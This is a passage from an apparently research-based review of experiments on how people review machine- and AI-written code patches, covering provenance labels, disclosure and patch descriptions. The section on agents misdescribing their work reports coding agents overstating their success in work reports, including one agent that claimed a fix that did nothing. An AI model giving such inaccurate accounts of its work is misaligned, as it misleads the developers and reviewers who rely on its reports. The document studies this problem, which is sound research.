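Experience gave participants only partial protection against poor patches. Among those with above-average Java experience, 60% of fixes were correct when they had the method name and 45% when they had a poor patch. One poor patch, which crudely deleted everything inside a loop, did no measurable harm. Tao and colleagues suggest that it looked too simple to be trusted. If they are right, poor patches do more harm when they look reasonable, and coding agents are better at writing patches of that kind.

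Participants did not just copy the patches they saw. Tao and colleagues had warned them that the patches might be wrong, told them that they were holding back additional tests, and asked them to justify each fix. People with poor patches spent about 16 minutes on a bug, nearly as long as those with only the method name. A company that measured only review time would therefore not have noticed that bad patches had misled them.

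This experiment tested repair, so it gives no detection rate. Someone may recognise that a patch is bad and still be unable to write a correct one. It does suggest that reviewers could take the simple precaution of reading the bug report and forming an idea of the right fix before looking at the patch. In the ratings case, a reviewer who first writes down what the page should show for zero, one and two ratings has a better chance of noticing the "2". Tao and colleagues did not test this precaution, but Braz and colleagues, whom Papotti and colleagues cite, tested a related instruction by asking 150 developers to review code. Developers told to look for security problems were more likely to find the vulnerability, and adding a checklist brought no significant further gain.

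### Newer studies with professionals and language models

Few experiments have repeated the Amsterdam design with professional reviewers and patches from language models. In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues wrote that earlier studies offer "limited insight" into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes. The most similar studies lack either an independent verdict on each patch or the reviewers' decision about whether it is correct.

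METR's study had no independent verdict on whether the patches were correct. Its maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written patches, whereas the students called only 22% of the correct patches correct. The tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but knowing the project very likely helped the maintainers.

*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) used expert review to check language models' fixes for bugs in LLVM, a compiler project with its own policy on AI tools. An LLVM expert examined patches that had passed all the tests and found some of them invalid, including some where the model had located the bug correctly but repaired it badly. On medium-difficulty problems, six of the ten combinations of agent and model produced no valid patch. The study relied on a single expert because reviewers' time is scarce in the LLVM community. It treats the expert's verdicts as correct,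 so it doesn't measure how often such an expert is wrong.

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the Amsterdam set-up. In that study, 111 students and 14 professionals compared security patches from two language models. But they chose which of two plausible patches they preferred, which doesn't show whether they would have noticed if the patch they chose was wrong.

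Anyone running a new experiment would also have to decide whose verdict counts as correct. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025) reports that human raters agreed unanimously on only 70.4% of 115 machine-made patches, and argues that such ratings are unreliable unless the raters share written criteria for each bug. Tao and colleagues' three evaluators initially agreed on 283 of 337 fixes (84%), and reached 97% only after clearing up misunderstandings about what the fixes did. The experts behind the Amsterdam verdicts also reached agreement through discussion, which a single reviewer approving a patch usually skips.

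## Experiments on telling reviewers that code came from an AI

The Amsterdam students moved towards patches from a tool they believed to be a security specialist, even when those patches were wrong. Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code could instead make them more careful. Many projects count on this when they ask for a provenance label. Spec Kit, a project quoted in *To Ban or not to Ban* (2026), warns contributors that undisclosed AI use makes it harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". Several experiments have tested how people react to such labels, but few checked whether reviewers then find more defects.

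### A false label on two adequate patches

Iannone and colleagues recruited 111 master's students at universities in Hamburg, Trento and Amsterdam, and 14 professionals at three companies. They analysed the answers of 79 students and all 14 professionals, after excluding people who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks.

Each participant worked through four vulnerabilities in real Java projects. Two were endless loops, one involved crafted ZIP archives, and one let a crafted XML document pull in sensitive files. For each vulnerability, they saw a patch by GPT-4o next to one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and knew only that both compiled and passed the tests. They rated both patches, chose one and explained why. They then read on a new page, falsely, that a person had written one of the patches and a language model the other, and could change their minds.

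That information was false, because language models had written all eight patches. In two of the four rounds the page credited the participant's chosen patch to a person, and in the other two to a language model. The researchers divided participants into four groups that differed in the order of these rounds and in which model's patch appeared on the left. The table shows how often participants switched to the other patch.

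| Participants | Switched when told a person wrote their choice | Switched when told an LLM wrote their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 30 of 158 (19.0%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| All | 12 of 186 (6.5%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The odds of switching were three times as high when the page credited the chosen patch to a language model (adjusted p = 0.004), and 3.5 times as high among students alone (adjusted p = 0.002). The professionals showed no difference, but they made too few choices to show whether they shared the students' bias. A rough 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio, calculated from the counts, runs from 0.13 to 7.6.

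It is also unclear how much of the students' switching came from distrust of AI. Participants who learned that a model had written their chosen patch also learned that a person had written the other one, so the experiment cannot separate distrust of models from trust in people. Some participants may just have changed their minds on a second look. Like the Amsterdam experiment, this one had no control group that chose again without new information.

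In 73% of the 372 explanations participants gave for their final choice, they did not comment on who had written the patches (72% for students and 79% for professionals). The label may still have influenced some of these choices, since 25 of the 44 switches came with such explanations. Participants switched in 19% of cases when they commented on authorship, compared with 9% when they didn't.

### What predicted the choice before the label

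Before they learned about the supposed authors, participants mostly chose the patch whose fix they understood and trusted. They had rated each patch on six five-point scales. Iannone and colleagues used the differences between the two patches' ratings to predict the choice:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{second patch})}{P(\text{first patch})} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k\,\Delta_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the second patch's rating on scale $k$ minus the first patch's. For the statement "I understand how this patch removes the security vulnerability", $\beta$ was 0.92. Each additional point in a patch's favour therefore multiplied the odds of choosing it by $e^{0.92}$, or about 2.5. Among students, this was the strongest predictor, at 2.8.

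Believing that a patch preserved the program's existing functions had a similar effect (2.6 for all participants). Believing that it removed the vulnerability multiplied the odds by 2.1, and believing that it needed no further changes multiplied them by 1.9. Understanding the patch's general intention made no clear difference once the model included the other ratings. The professionals made only 56 choices, too few to show which ratings mattered to them.

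These ratings show how well participants felt they understood a patch, but nobody tested their understanding. A reviewer can also understand how a fix works and still miss a defect, as with the ratings patch from the web shop.

The experiment measured which patches participants preferred, not whether they could detect defects. The researchers had checked by hand that both patches in each pair fixed the vulnerability without changing the program's other behavior, so neither choice was wrong, and every switch replaced one adequate patch with another. Participants couldn't reject both patches. One turned down a patch because it "still seems to have a security vulnerability", which was a false alarm if the researchers' check was right, but the researchers did not score such remarks. The same preference for human work would do harm if only the patch credited to a person were defective.

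### More time on labelled code

An eye-tracking experiment came closer to ordinary code review. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded where 32 practitioners from 20 organisations looked while they reviewed four pull requests. The participants averaged seven years of industry experience. Each pull request contained one Python file of about 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each.

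People had written all the code, which came from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers told participants to imagine a company that let its developers use a fictional internal chatbot called CodeForgeAI, as long as they labelled its code. In some files, a highlighted comment above a passage attributed it to CodeForgeAI and gave the time and the prompt, the instruction a developer had supposedly typed.

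The experiment had a crossover design in which every participant reviewed two files with labels and two without, in alternation. The researchers used eight orders, with four participants for each, so that some people saw a given passage with a label and others saw it without one. They could then separate the effect of the label from the difficulty of the passage and each person's reading speed.

The researchers measured time by adding up the durations of fixations, when the eye rests on one point for more than 200 milliseconds. They measured thoroughness by the length of saccades, the jumps between fixations. Short jumps suggest close reading, and long ones suggest skimming. They modelled the label's effects on a logarithmic scale, so $e$ raised to the estimate gives the approximate ratio between the measurements for labelled and unlabelled code.

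| Measure | Estimated effect of the label | 95% credible interval | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixation time | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.56 | 39% longer (9% to 75%) |
| Saccade length | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.10 | 1% longer (7% shorter to 11% longer) |

The 39% is only a guide, because the label's effect on time differed between passages. It made almost no difference on very short or simple passages. It added about 5 seconds on a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to read, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex 25-line passage.

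Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on code labelled as AI-generated but did not read it more thoroughly. The second claim depends on how well saccade length, the distance the eyes jump while reading, measures thoroughness. A reviewer who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length both times, but may still notice something on the second reading that they missed on the first.

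The prompt may also account for some of the extra time. Fourteen participants said they used it in their review, to check whether the code did what the developer had asked for or to understand the code's purpose. Some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code. The experiment can't separate this effect from wariness of AI, because the label always included a prompt. A label without one, such as the kernel's Assisted-by tag, might have had a smaller effect because it gives reviewers nothing to compare the code with.

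In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 said that what they looked for depended on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected few logical errors and concentrated on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. If the ratings patch had been labeled as AI-written, reviewers who mostly checked style would probably have missed the "2".

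### Whether labels change how many defects reviewers find

The eye-tracking experiment did not answer this question, because the researchers did not count how many faults participants found. They had put faults into all four files, such as a wrong variable or function call, but told participants that their performance would not be assessed.

Together, the two experiments show that a label can change which patch people prefer and how long they look at code, but neither change necessarily affects how many defects they find. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers who looked at faulty code for longer also found more bugs. However, people naturally keep looking at a bug they have just spotted, so they may have looked longer because they found it.

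*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports a direct test in which 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to the code. The researchers varied the revision's correctness, the code's complexity, and whether the label named a person or an AI as the author. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions for either correct or incorrect revisions. A small effect is still possible, and a single suggested revision gives a reviewer less to search through than a whole pull request.

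A smaller experiment did find a benefit. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, asked 28 participants to check and repair code written by GitHub Copilot, and told only half of them where it came from. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), those who knew searched and verified more and repaired the code better. The task may explain why the result differs from that of the larger experiment. People repairing code must work out what is wrong with it, so extra checking can directly improve their repairs, whereas reviewers can accept or reject a revision without finding the fault. With about 14 people in each group, chance differences in skill could also have affected the result.

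Rahman and colleagues describe the evidence on whether labels alone affect review outcomes as mixed. The larger experiment deserves more weight on defect detection because it had far more participants and measured the decision reviewers actually make. Its results give projects little reason to expect that a label alone will stop wrong patches.

### The penalty for honest disclosure

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier studies in which people judged authors or their work less favourably when AI or another machine was involved. In 13 experiments on tasks from analytics to creative writing, Schilke and Reimann found that people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI, even if only for proofreading. Gai and colleagues found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology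 company rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. In a study done before language models were common, Huang and colleagues found that participants rejected patches more often when they were labelled as machine-written.

Butler and colleagues did not find this penalty at Microsoft. They asked 447 of its engineers to review the same four pieces of code. Each came with a message that the author either had or had not used AI, and the author appeared as either a junior or a very senior engineer. Disclosing AI use changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). The penalty Gai and colleagues found would be about −0.28 on the same scale, well outside that interval. Ratings of the code and the number of comments didn't change measurably either.

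Familiarity with AI probably explains much of the difference. At Microsoft, 98% of participants used AI to write code, while only 41% of engineers at the Chinese company had adopted it, and almost all of the penalty there came from reviewers who had not. But the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the disclosure, which was one sentence in a short message, and the researchers did not ask whether they had noticed it. At least some did, since 28 of 238 optional written responses about labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 about unlabelled code.

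The wording of a label may matter too. The Microsoft message described a person as the author and AI as their assistant, while Iannone and colleagues credited a whole patch to a language model. Reviewers may object less to AI-written code if a person takes responsibility for it, and a sign-off shows who that person is. No experiment has compared the same label with and without a sign-off.

The Microsoft engineers did, however, rate identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it appeared under a junior engineer's name. Three of the four pieces of code contained deliberate bugs, eight in all, but the paper doesn't report whether the labels affected how many bugs reviewers found.

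Project rules can penalise disclosure even if reviewers judge the code fairly. Suppose a project sends every labelled patch to a second reviewer, which costs the submitter $c$ days of waiting. Let $q$ be the chance that maintainers catch someone who hides their AI use, and $L$ the cost of being caught, measured in days. A submitter who considers only these costs will disclose if

$$c < qL.$$

If the second review takes two days and the penalty for being caught hiding AI use is equivalent to 20 days, developers benefit on average from hiding it unless maintainers catch more than one offender in ten. Maintainers may not catch that many, because the developers in Tang and colleagues' study could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without a label.

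A project can raise $L$, but this can harm contributors who wrote their patches themselves. Deno, a software project whose rules are quoted in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), promises no penalty for using AI tools but threatens to reject any pull request it suspects of undisclosed AI use. If maintainers can't reliably recognise AI-written code, they will reject some of these contributors by mistake.

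Disclosure is rare outside the Linux kernel too. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined eight scientific Python projects that all ask contributors to disclose AI use. In the median project, only 4.56% of pull requests from 2026 carried a disclosure. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* found that submitters disclosed AI use at the start in 13.9% of the pull requests that maintainers marked as slop, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. A rule that sent only labelled patches to stricter review would therefore have missed about six in seven of these slop pull requests.

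### Using labels to sort patches and trace them later

Projects can still use labels to decide who should review a patch and how. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a project called picoclaw that asks submitters to label their patches as fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated, or mostly human-written. Terraform, a tool for managing computing infrastructure, asks people who submit pull requests through an AI agent to mark the title "for expedited processing". Offering faster processing at least gives submitters a reason to add the label.

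But a project can apply stricter review where mistakes are likely without relying on submitters' honesty. In the experiment with 385 participants, complex code led reviewers to accept more wrong revisions, and the label made no clear difference. Maintainers can see whether a patch is complex, so they can ask for a second reviewer on every complex patch, whoever wrote it. This would also cover complex AI code that wasn't disclosed, and submitters would lose nothing by disclosing. It would not help with the ratings patch, which is short and simple.

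Labels are more useful after something has gone wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a lasting record of the code's origin helps a team reconstruct an incident. It also warns that one pull request may combine human code, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs, and that a single label can't distinguish them. Reviewers may also stop noticing labels if nearly every patch carries one.

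Butler and colleagues ask which facts about an author a review tool should display. A tool could store the label with the code but hide it until the reviewer has decided. The team could then trace a model's patches later, and the label could not bias the decision. The Linux kernel maintainers took the opposite approach when they dropped the tag from the stored message and suggested disclosing AI use in the cover letter. The drawback of hiding the label is that a reviewer who doesn't know that a model wrote the code has no reason to ask what the submitter told it to do.

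## Whether documentation helps people understand machine-made patches

A reviewer can learn from a label who wrote a patch, but not what the patch does. They need a description for that, and coding agents now write many of the descriptions themselves. A 2012 experiment suggests that descriptions can help people understand what a machine-made patch does, but a program derived those descriptions from the code by fixed rules. A language model isn't bound by such rules and can fluently describe a change that the patch doesn't contain.

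### Descriptions derived from the code

*A Human Study of Patch Maintainability* (Fry, Landau and Weimer, 2012) examined whether machine-made patches leave code that later developers find hard to maintain. The study used 32 real defects from six open-source programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters. The machine patches came from GenProg, a repair tool that assembles patches from existing code by a process modelled on evolution.

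To describe these patches, the researchers adapted a tool called DeltaDoc. It works through the code with symbols in place of actual values and notes the conditions under which the program reaches each statement. It does this for the code before and after the patch, then writes out the differences in a fixed form: "When calling A(), If X, do Y Instead of Z". For the ratings patch from the web shop, such a tool would produce something like this:

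```text
When calling average_rating(ratings),
  If len(ratings) < 2,
    return 0
  Instead of
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

The tool copies the condition from the code, so the "2" has to appear. A person or a model describing the same patch could write "returns 0 for products without ratings" and leave out the products with one rating. Fry and colleagues also switched off several of DeltaDoc's rules for shortening its output, such as one that dropped conditions it classified as unrelated to the changed statement.

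The experiment compared five versions of the code: the faulty original, a human patch the project kept, a human patch it later reverted, a machine patch, and the same machine patch with its derived description as a comment. The researchers also added any commit message the developers had written to the human patches as a comment.

Each participant saw 23 fragments of 50 lines and answered one question about each, such as what value a variable has at a certain line or what must be true for the program to reach that line. Earlier research had found that developers ask such questions when maintaining code. Participants had no time limit, could not run the code, and never saw two versions of the same bug.

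Of the 157 participants, 41 were students and 116 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 34.7%, which was one standard deviation below the students' average. That left 102 people and about 2,100 answers.

People took 20.9% longer to reach a correct answer about the human patches that projects had kept than about the original code, and 10.6% less time for the documented machine patches. Fry and colleagues add these figures to get a difference of 31.5%, but the documented machine patches took about 26% less time than the human patches. The difference in time was only just statistically significant (p < 0.048), and differences in accuracy between the types of patch were not significant (p = 0.066).

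Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. Their confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.18), accounting for about 3% of the variation in whether an answer was right. Their ratings of how maintainable the code was correlated even more weakly with accuracy (0.13).

Many participants said that comments make code easier to maintain, but the number of comments predicted little. In one reverted patch to Wireshark, a tool for analysing network traffic, comments made up almost half the lines, yet only 20% of answers were correct. One comment discussed Kerberos, a login protocol, although the code around it saved a file. The comment was apparently the commit message for a larger change. On another Wireshark fragment, which had no comments, 75% of answers were correct.

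### Understanding a patch without judging it

It is hard to say how much of the saved time came from the descriptions. No human patch received a derived description, so the main comparison changed both the patch and its documentation. Comparing machine patches with and without descriptions would isolate the descriptions' effect. On average, only the documented machine patches saved time over the original code, but Fry and colleagues report no significance test for that comparison. They also designed the descriptions to state what a patch changed, not why, so the experiment can't show whether explaining the reasons helps.

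The larger gap is that nobody had to decide whether a patch was correct. Fry and colleagues chose patches that, by their account, had passed all the tests, and did not assess their correctness. One of their examples shows why correctness matters. A PHP function called `substr_compare` wrongly treated "abc" and "abcde" as equal because it shortened the comparison to the length of the first string. PHP's developers deleted the three lines that did this.

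GenProg instead changed a helper function that trims unwanted characters from the end of a string. The original function removed these characters one by one until it reached one it should keep. The patched version reduced the string's length by exactly one and then ran a loop that did nothing. The derived comment on the new line read "Do set len = len - 1".

Participants answered questions about this documented patch 6.05% more accurately than questions about the original code, while the developers' patch made them 0.25% less accurate. Fry and colleagues call the two patches functionally equivalent because both passed the test for the bug and 8,471 others. But the documented patch uses a helper that shortens every string by one, so it can't remove three trailing spaces, which the old code could do. The comment is true, but someone who reads it can say what value `len` has on the next line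 without noticing that the patch broke this behavior.

Many of the other machine patches were probably wrong too. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar tools and found that the overwhelming majority were incorrect. Most did not even produce the right outputs for the tests, and errors in the original testing set-up had hidden this.

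In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) used the same PHP bug but required people to choose. They asked 12 doctoral students with programming experience to fix it, along with a bug in an image library. Six of the students received five patches for each bug, all of which passed the tests but only one of which was correct. These six also received a written explanation of the bug and a warning that passing patches could be wrong. They submitted about as many correct fixes as the six without patches, and those who used a supplied patch mostly picked a wrong one.

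For the PHP bug, the correct patch disabled the same three lines that PHP's developers had deleted. Participants spent only about 3% of their time on patches that removed code like this. A wrong patch made the shortening depend on a variable, `ht`, and one participant searched the whole file to learn what `ht` was for. A derived description would have stated the new condition, but the participant would still have had to work out whether string comparison should depend on it.

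*A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"* (2014) raises a related objection to having outsiders judge patches. Assessing a patch requires understanding the bug report, the chain of causes behind the bug and the patch's possible side effects. People who don't know the program can only judge whether the code "looks good". Tao and colleagues' debugging experiment based its "good" and "poor" labels on the survey that the review criticized. Cambronero and colleagues note that only three of the five "good" patches in that experiment were correct.

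### How often agents misdescribe their work

Estimates of how often agents' descriptions are wrong range from under 2% to more than a third, mainly because researchers have measured different things. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared the language of pull request descriptions with that of the patches and concluded that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with their code. On one measure of similarity in meaning, agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93. But such measures mostly detect whether two texts share a topic. The description "Returns 0 for products without ratings" would probably score well despite its omission, because it is plainly about the ratings patch.

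Gong and colleagues used a rough measure that flagged 1.7% of agents' pull requests as having mismatched descriptions, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest, which might suggest that reviewers notice a bad description and reject the patch.

Most of that gap comes from Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatches and had only eight of them merged. Some were probably unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty patches and for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). According to their figures, projects still merged 107 of the other agents' 172 mismatched pull requests despite their misleading descriptions. That is 62%, compared with about 82% of those agents' other pull requests. The mismatched ones also received fewer reviews and comments on average.

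Checking individual claims gives a much higher figure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that agents gave users with records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. Each report contained about six claims that the researchers could confirm or refute, so most claims could be sound even in a report counted among the 162.

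The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent overstated its success. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. The page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect. A reviewer who compared the agent's report with the changed line would have found that they matched, and would have had to look at code outside the patch to find the error.

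The 37% figure isn't an estimate for pull requests, because agents write these reports for the developer who gave them the task, who may correct mistakes before anyone else sees the patch. But Gong and colleagues' measure would usually miss the most common fault, a real change that does less than the agent claims.

For *Between the Commits* (2026), two language models graded about 3,900 statements that an AI had made while building one codebase. They judged about 94% of specific, checkable facts to be accurate, about 90% of explanations of how something worked or why it failed, and 79% of proposed designs and fixes. The grades come from other models and cover a single project, so the order matters more than the exact figures. It suggests that reviewers should be most careful when the text proposes a design or fix.

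### Whether explanations expose mistakes or hide them

Good explanations could help reviewers notice that a patch is wrong, but persuasive explanations could also lead them to stop checking. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) offers some evidence that explanations can help. It presents a tool that forms hypotheses about a bug and tests them, as a careful developer would. In the paper's human study, the tool's explanations could improve developers' assessment of patches. Most of the students in the study also said they missed the explanations when they didn't have them, though people can like an explanation that doesn't help them.

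A larger experiment found no such benefit, although it used assertions instead of patches. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at some point in a program and raises an error if it isn't. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, a series of short functions that worked correctly. Each function came with a model-written assertion about its result, and the programmers had to decide whether the assertion was right.

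Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. One function returned the elements common to two lists, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates, so the result for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] would be [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of those who saw it recognised the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

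Some participants also saw a plain-English comment explaining the assertion. The comment either matched the assertion exactly, added a condition, left one out, or did both. Even exact comments brought no significant improvement over having no comment. Comments that left out a condition did the most harm. With them, people judged 54.3% of assertions correctly, compared with 62.7% without a comment. That difference could be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments. Confidence also rose, from 3.99 to 4.25 on a scale that ended at 5.

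The comment "returns 0 for products without ratings" has this kind of omission. It is true and sounds complete, so a reader who trusts it has less reason to examine the condition in the code. If the assertion is wrong, an exact comment repeats the mistake in English, and the reader still has to compare the comment with what the function should do. That may be why even good comments didn't help.

Extra time did seem to help people catch wrong assertions. Those who caught one had taken 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one had taken 97. The researchers also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. When these programmers relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. They often worked through an example that might break the assertion, but mostly to confirm a suspicion, so someone who accepts a fluent explanation would probably skip this check. The functions were small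 and the assertions came from older models, so the percentages may not apply to patches by current agents.

Explanations may also make people more likely to defer to an AI reviewer. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* describes an online experiment in which 34 people received an AI's recommendation about a piece of code. They followed it most often when it came with a moderate amount of explanation. Some gave agreement with the AI as a reason for their decision, but only when they had seen an explanation. The 2026 paper doesn't establish whether this made their decisions worse. Finding out would require comparing correct and flawed recommendations at each level of explanation, which the paper suggests as a next step.

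### What reviewers say they need

Reviewers seem to share some of these doubts. Rahman and colleagues surveyed reviewers on what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For human pull requests, the most common answer was tests of the risky behaviour, at 41.0%. For AI pull requests, 23.8% chose tests, while 55.2% chose their own ability to reason through all the critical cases, compared with 28.5% for human ones. An explanation from the person responsible, or the pull request's description, was chosen by 15.9% for human pull requests and 8.8% for AI ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

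To check complicated logic, 65.0% of respondents said they would run or inspect the tests of an AI pull request, compared with 52.1% for a human one. They use tests to investigate a patch but are less willing to treat a passing result as a reason to approve it. They also said they spend relatively less time working out an AI patch's purpose from its description and more time running the code. One respondent said, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

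The survey also asked which two items reviewers would most like to have before they start. The table shows the share who chose each.

| Item | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Clear statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| Small reproduction of the problem, or a test written first | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| Smaller pull requests in stages | 40.2% | 33.5% |
| Summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
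| Statement that "I can explain and maintain this change" | 16.3% | 33.9% |

A statement of intent remained the most popular item, but the two items about AI use and responsibility gained the most. Just naming a future maintainer did not become more popular. Reviewers seem to want someone to say they understand the patch, which a sign-off like the Linux kernel's does not certify.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a second paper from October 2026 by the same researchers, examines the earlier decision of whether to review a pull request at all. Respondents were more willing to spend time on an AI pull request if it had limited scope, a rationale based on the project's needs, and evidence beyond the automatic checks. They also wanted a submitter who responds to questions and someone to look after the code once it is merged. The paper argues that when these are missing, the reviewer has to do the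 submitter's work. In the survey, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI ones became common.

The two papers appear to report the same survey, so their close agreement is not independent confirmation. Both record what reviewers say they want, but neither tested whether reviewers who get these items catch more defects. The two items that gained the most are also hard for a reviewer to verify, because a finished patch doesn't show which lines a person edited, and a submitter can promise to explain a change without understanding it.

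### Contents that a reviewer can check independently

Reading a pull request is often not enough to tell whether anyone verified the patch. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) tried to measure this for 1,454 pairs of agent and human pull requests. A language model judged whether each pull request contained evidence that suited the change, such as an integration test for a changed interface. For unit tests, which check small pieces of code, the study applied a fixed rule based on the changed files and the project's existing tests.

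Agents did better, contrary to the researchers' prediction. But part of the advantage was associated with features such as links to bug reports, and after the researchers adjusted for such features and for size, no clear difference remained on the measure decided by the rule. They conclude that the model's judgements partly reflected how a pull request was presented. People also found the task hard. Two raters who labelled 25 pull requests by hand agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.154, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the model's labels were far less accurate than the researchers had required in advance.

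An explanation is easier to check if someone can run it. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) presents a tool that turns its explanation of a bug into a test, which tries many generated inputs and checks whether a stated property holds. If the bug still appears after the patch, the test fails. The tool rejected 105 of 245 incorrect patches by agents (43%) and 19 of 151 correct ones (13%), which raised the share of correct patches among those remaining from 38% to 49%.

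By the earlier formula, the tool multiplied the odds that a patch was wrong by about 0.65. This makes it a weaker filter than the Amsterdam students, whose factor was 0.45, but it rejected far fewer good patches. The two sets of patches differ too much for a close comparison. Many of the wrong patches the tool missed fixed the reported bug but broke something else, as the ratings patch does.

AI reviewers can also propose fixes that developers can test. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found that language models caught about 99% of faulty programs whether or not they had to explain and repair the fault. If 10 of every 100 programs were faulty, asking for an explanation and a fix would raise the expected number of good programs rejected from 3.3 to 5.3. However, running the proposed fix against the tests gives the developer a better basis for a decision than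 a verdict alone.

The evidence suggests sorting the contents of a patch record by what a reviewer can do with them without trusting whoever wrote them.

| Content | Independent check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions and results | Derive them again from the old and new code | Whether anyone wants the new behaviour |
| Steps that reproduce the bug | Run them on the old code, then on the new | Side effects on other inputs |
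| Inputs with old and new outputs | Run both versions and add further inputs | Inputs that nobody tries |
| Purpose of the change | Read the original bug report or ask the person who wanted it | Cases that the report doesn't mention |
| Claimed cause of the bug | Change only that cause and see whether the bug disappears | Whether there are other causes |
| Model used and lines written by AI | Usually none from the patch alone | Whether the record is true |
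| Submitter's claim to understand the patch | Ask what happens in a particular case | Cases that the reviewer doesn't ask about |

For the ratings patch, the most useful entry would be a short list of inputs and outputs. The derived description helps with choosing them because it includes the condition `len(ratings) < 2`. The behaviour changes between one rating and two, so a careful reviewer or a simple tool would try both, as well as the case from the bug report.

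| Ratings | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Crash | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Anyone can reproduce these results by running the two versions. A reviewer who knows that a single rating of 5 should still count can see the defect in the middle row, even if nobody can explain why the model wrote "2". None of these experiments tested whether such a list helps reviewers catch more wrong patches.

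## Whether developers find faults in code they had an AI write

When the documentation leaves doubts about a patch, a reviewer can ask the submitter. The Linux kernel also relies on submitters, requiring them to review AI-generated code before they sign for it. Such rules assume that people who had a model write their code know it well enough to notice its faults. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this assumption in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* by having people search for faults in code they had written, code they had produced with a language model, and code they had never seen.

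### Three programs with inserted faults

The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers, all of whom knew at least basic Java. The three short tasks, each requiring a single method, were to remove the last line break from a text, turn a percentage into a grade, and calculate an invoice. Each participant solved one task alone and another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition so that an easy task would not always favour the same condition.

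The researchers ran each participant's two solutions through prepared tests and asked for corrections until the code passed. The experimenter then inserted four faults into each solution, and participants searched for them by reading the code without running it. For the third task, participants searched a ready-made solution with five faults. They did not expect to search for faults, because the researchers had described the study as being about code quality and efficiency.

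This invented, simplified version of the line break task shows one type of fault they used, a whole number that is off by one:

```diff
 static String removeLastLineBreak(String text) {
     if (text.endsWith("\n")) {
-        return text.substring(0, text.length() - 1);
+        return text.substring(0, text.length() - 2);
     }
     return text;
 }
```

The original line, marked with a minus sign, removes only the last character. The faulty line removes the last two, so "hello" followed by a line break becomes "hell". Participants saw only the faulty version, next to the task description and an example of how to call the method. The "2" in the web shop's ratings patch is the same kind of mistake. Other inserted faults reversed a condition or changed a plus to a minus.

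### How many faults they found

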